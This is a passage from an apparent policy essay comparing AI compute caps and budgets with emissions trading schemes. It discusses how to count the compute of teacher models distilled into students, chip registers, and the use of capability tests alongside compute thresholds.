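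**A yearly budget for one developer** is closest to an ordinary emissions inventory, and direct plus rented compute fits it well. Counting only direct compute would again give zero and would reward the sale-and-leaseback described earlier.

Counting upstream compute would charge the student's developer 9.8 × 10^25 operations, almost twice its budget, in a year when it ran 1.7 × 10^24. A rival that had trained an identical teacher in-house before the budget began would be charged only 1.7 × 10^24 for the same student. The rule would favour companies that already own large models, which lawmakers probably don't want. If they excluded upstream compute, they would still need to charge a developer for runs it commissions. Otherwise it could pay a contractor to train a teacher on the contractor's budget and save its own budget for students.

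A yearly budget does not limit the size of a model, though. A developer could train the teacher from July to June, use 4.8 × 10^25 operations in each calendar year, and stay within a budget of 5 × 10^25 both years. Banking unused allowances would make this easier. Korea and Tokyo both let companies carry some forward, which does little harm when the allowances are for carbon dioxide. But a developer that saved two years of its compute budget could use 1.5 × 10^26 operations on a single run in the third year.

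A cap on the **worldwide total** should count each operation once, where it happens, as the EU ETS does with emissions. The companies that run the chips report 1.13 × 10^26 operations, which is the true total and well below the cap. Adding customers' rentals would double the sum to 2.26 × 10^26, and the cap would appear to have been exceeded.

A regulator could copy Korea and enlarge the cap to make room for the second entry. As in Korea, the real total allowed under the cap would then depend on how much is counted twice. A developer that moved 10^24 operations from rented machines to its own would free 10^24 allowances and could use them to run another 10^24 operations on its own machines, doubling its real compute while the total of all entries stayed the same. A regulator couldn't make even a rough adjustment for upstream compute, because nobody knows when setting the cap how many student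 models each teacher model will have.

A worldwide cap also doesn't limit how much of the total one developer can use. In the example, the teacher alone accounts for 85% of the year's operations, and the cap would let one developer use the full 2 × 10^26 for one model. Lawmakers who worry about both the overall pace and the largest models would need two caps, with different entries counting towards each.

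### Objections to the comparison with emissions

The most serious objection is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, whereas carbon dioxide causes the harm that climate policy tries to prevent. Compute has also become a worse proxy. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on GPT-4o with further reasoning training and runs for longer before answering. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, though the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A total that counts all operations equally would barely reflect that improvement. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through training that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

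A more complete count of compute may be a worse measure of capability, unlike a more complete emissions inventory, which measures harm better. This is because the compute count gives a teacher model's last and least useful operation the same weight as an operation spent training the student model to reason. Efficiency also improves, so a fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage as it did before.

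How much this objection matters depends on what the compute figure is used for. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and reviewing the threshold twice a year. A rough proxy is good enough for that, since the examination can correct mistakes. A cap forbids any model over the limit, even a harmless one, without further examination. The objection is therefore much stronger against caps than against thresholds, and stronger still against caps that count upstream compute in full.

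A related objection is that capabilities cannot be added across models the way tonnes of emissions can be added across sources. Two models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^25. A ceiling on each model therefore cannot allow trading, because a developer who bought another's unused allowance could train the large model the ceiling was meant to prevent. The objection does not apply to a worldwide total, because operations can be added. A government that wants to slow the whole industry or share out scarce chips can use such a total without claiming anything about capability.

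The easiest objection to meet seems to be that emissions accounts restart each January while a model's compute accumulates. Carbon dioxide accumulates too, and the yearly account is a convention for measuring additions to the stock. Tokyo already settles its accounts over five years. If the run identifiers described earlier include dates, a regulator can total the entries by year for a developer's budget or by model for a ceiling.

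Upstream compute differs from upstream emissions because a teacher model can be reused. Buying another tonne of steel causes somebody to make more, so reporting upstream emissions can change what happens upstream. A developer that downloads an existing teacher causes no further training, and counting the teacher's 9.6 × 10^25 operations toward the student's total gives the teacher's developer no reason to act differently. Counting them can make sense when the student's developer orders a new teacher, or when companies train teachers because they expect to sell the outputs. For a teacher that is already public, the only good reason to record it is to learn what the student may have inherited.

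Emissions schemes also have to deal with secrecy, and the EU border levy does so by using default figures. A compute regulator could likewise treat an undocumented teacher as above the ceiling until somebody shows otherwise. It could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. That check would catch many students of undeclared teachers, but it would also catch developers who had found a more efficient method. The regulator could therefore use it as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of undeclared compute.

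### Chip records, organisations and measured capabilities

Some of these difficulties disappear if the regulator stops asking what a model learned from and records only where chips run. A register of large clusters could then be the whole system. Erben and colleagues propose such a register only as a way to find undeclared runs.

There is a good case for counting compute at the source with a chip register. The EU ETS counts at the source and has the cleanest accounts of any scheme above, and China's national market stopped counting purchased electricity partly because of the work involved. A chip register would also catch the runs that matter most. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, training the teacher would take 100,000 chips four weeks, which is hard to hide. Training the student and generating its text would take 1,000 chips about seven weeks.

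A regulator capping the worldwide total needs only a chip register with reports of use, provided that almost every country takes part and the reports separate training from other work. To cap each developer's compute, the regulator also needs customers' names. The register is not enough to cap the compute behind a single model, because it would show that 1,000 chips were busy but not that their user had downloaded a teacher model trained with 50 times as much compute as the job. This gap closes as coverage improves, because fewer teachers will have been trained outside the register. Counting upstream compute is therefore a substitute for a cap that reaches everyone, and lawmakers could plan to stop requiring it once such a cap exists.

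Others would regulate the organisation. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of similar models, because two models can differ by only a little fine-tuning. Epoch AI lists regulating organisations or particular applications as a way to avoid disputes about what counts as training compute. A company that trains both the teacher and student models would then have one set of duties, and nobody would need to decide which model an experiment belonged to.

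This suits a company with many models and a large budget. It is less useful for the case that makes upstream compute worth discussing, because at $2 per chip-hour the student and its text cost about $2.4 million, and a small firm could make them without reaching a threshold based on size or spending. A rule for organisations also has to define which organisations it covers, and if it does so by compute, the regulator still has to add up direct and rented operations.

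Testing the student model's capabilities directly should reveal whether it can do something dangerous, regardless of whether it learned from a teacher, better data or a cleverer method. The EU AI Act already allows for such a judgement, since the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even when its compute is below the threshold. For a strong student trained with 1.7 × 10^24 operations, testing capabilities seems more sensible than adding a share of the teacher's compute to the student's total.

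Capability tests come too late to enforce a cap, because they need a trained model and a cap is supposed to prevent some models from being trained. Developers allocate compute before training begins, as Epoch AI points out, so a regulator can act on the planned figure. Test results also depend on the tools a model has, such as a web browser or a coding environment, and users can add these after the test. A regulator might reasonably use compute to decide which runs need permission and capability tests to decide which models may be released. Testers could then use the upstream entry to choose which student models to examine first, and an estimate accurate to within a factor of several would be enough for that.
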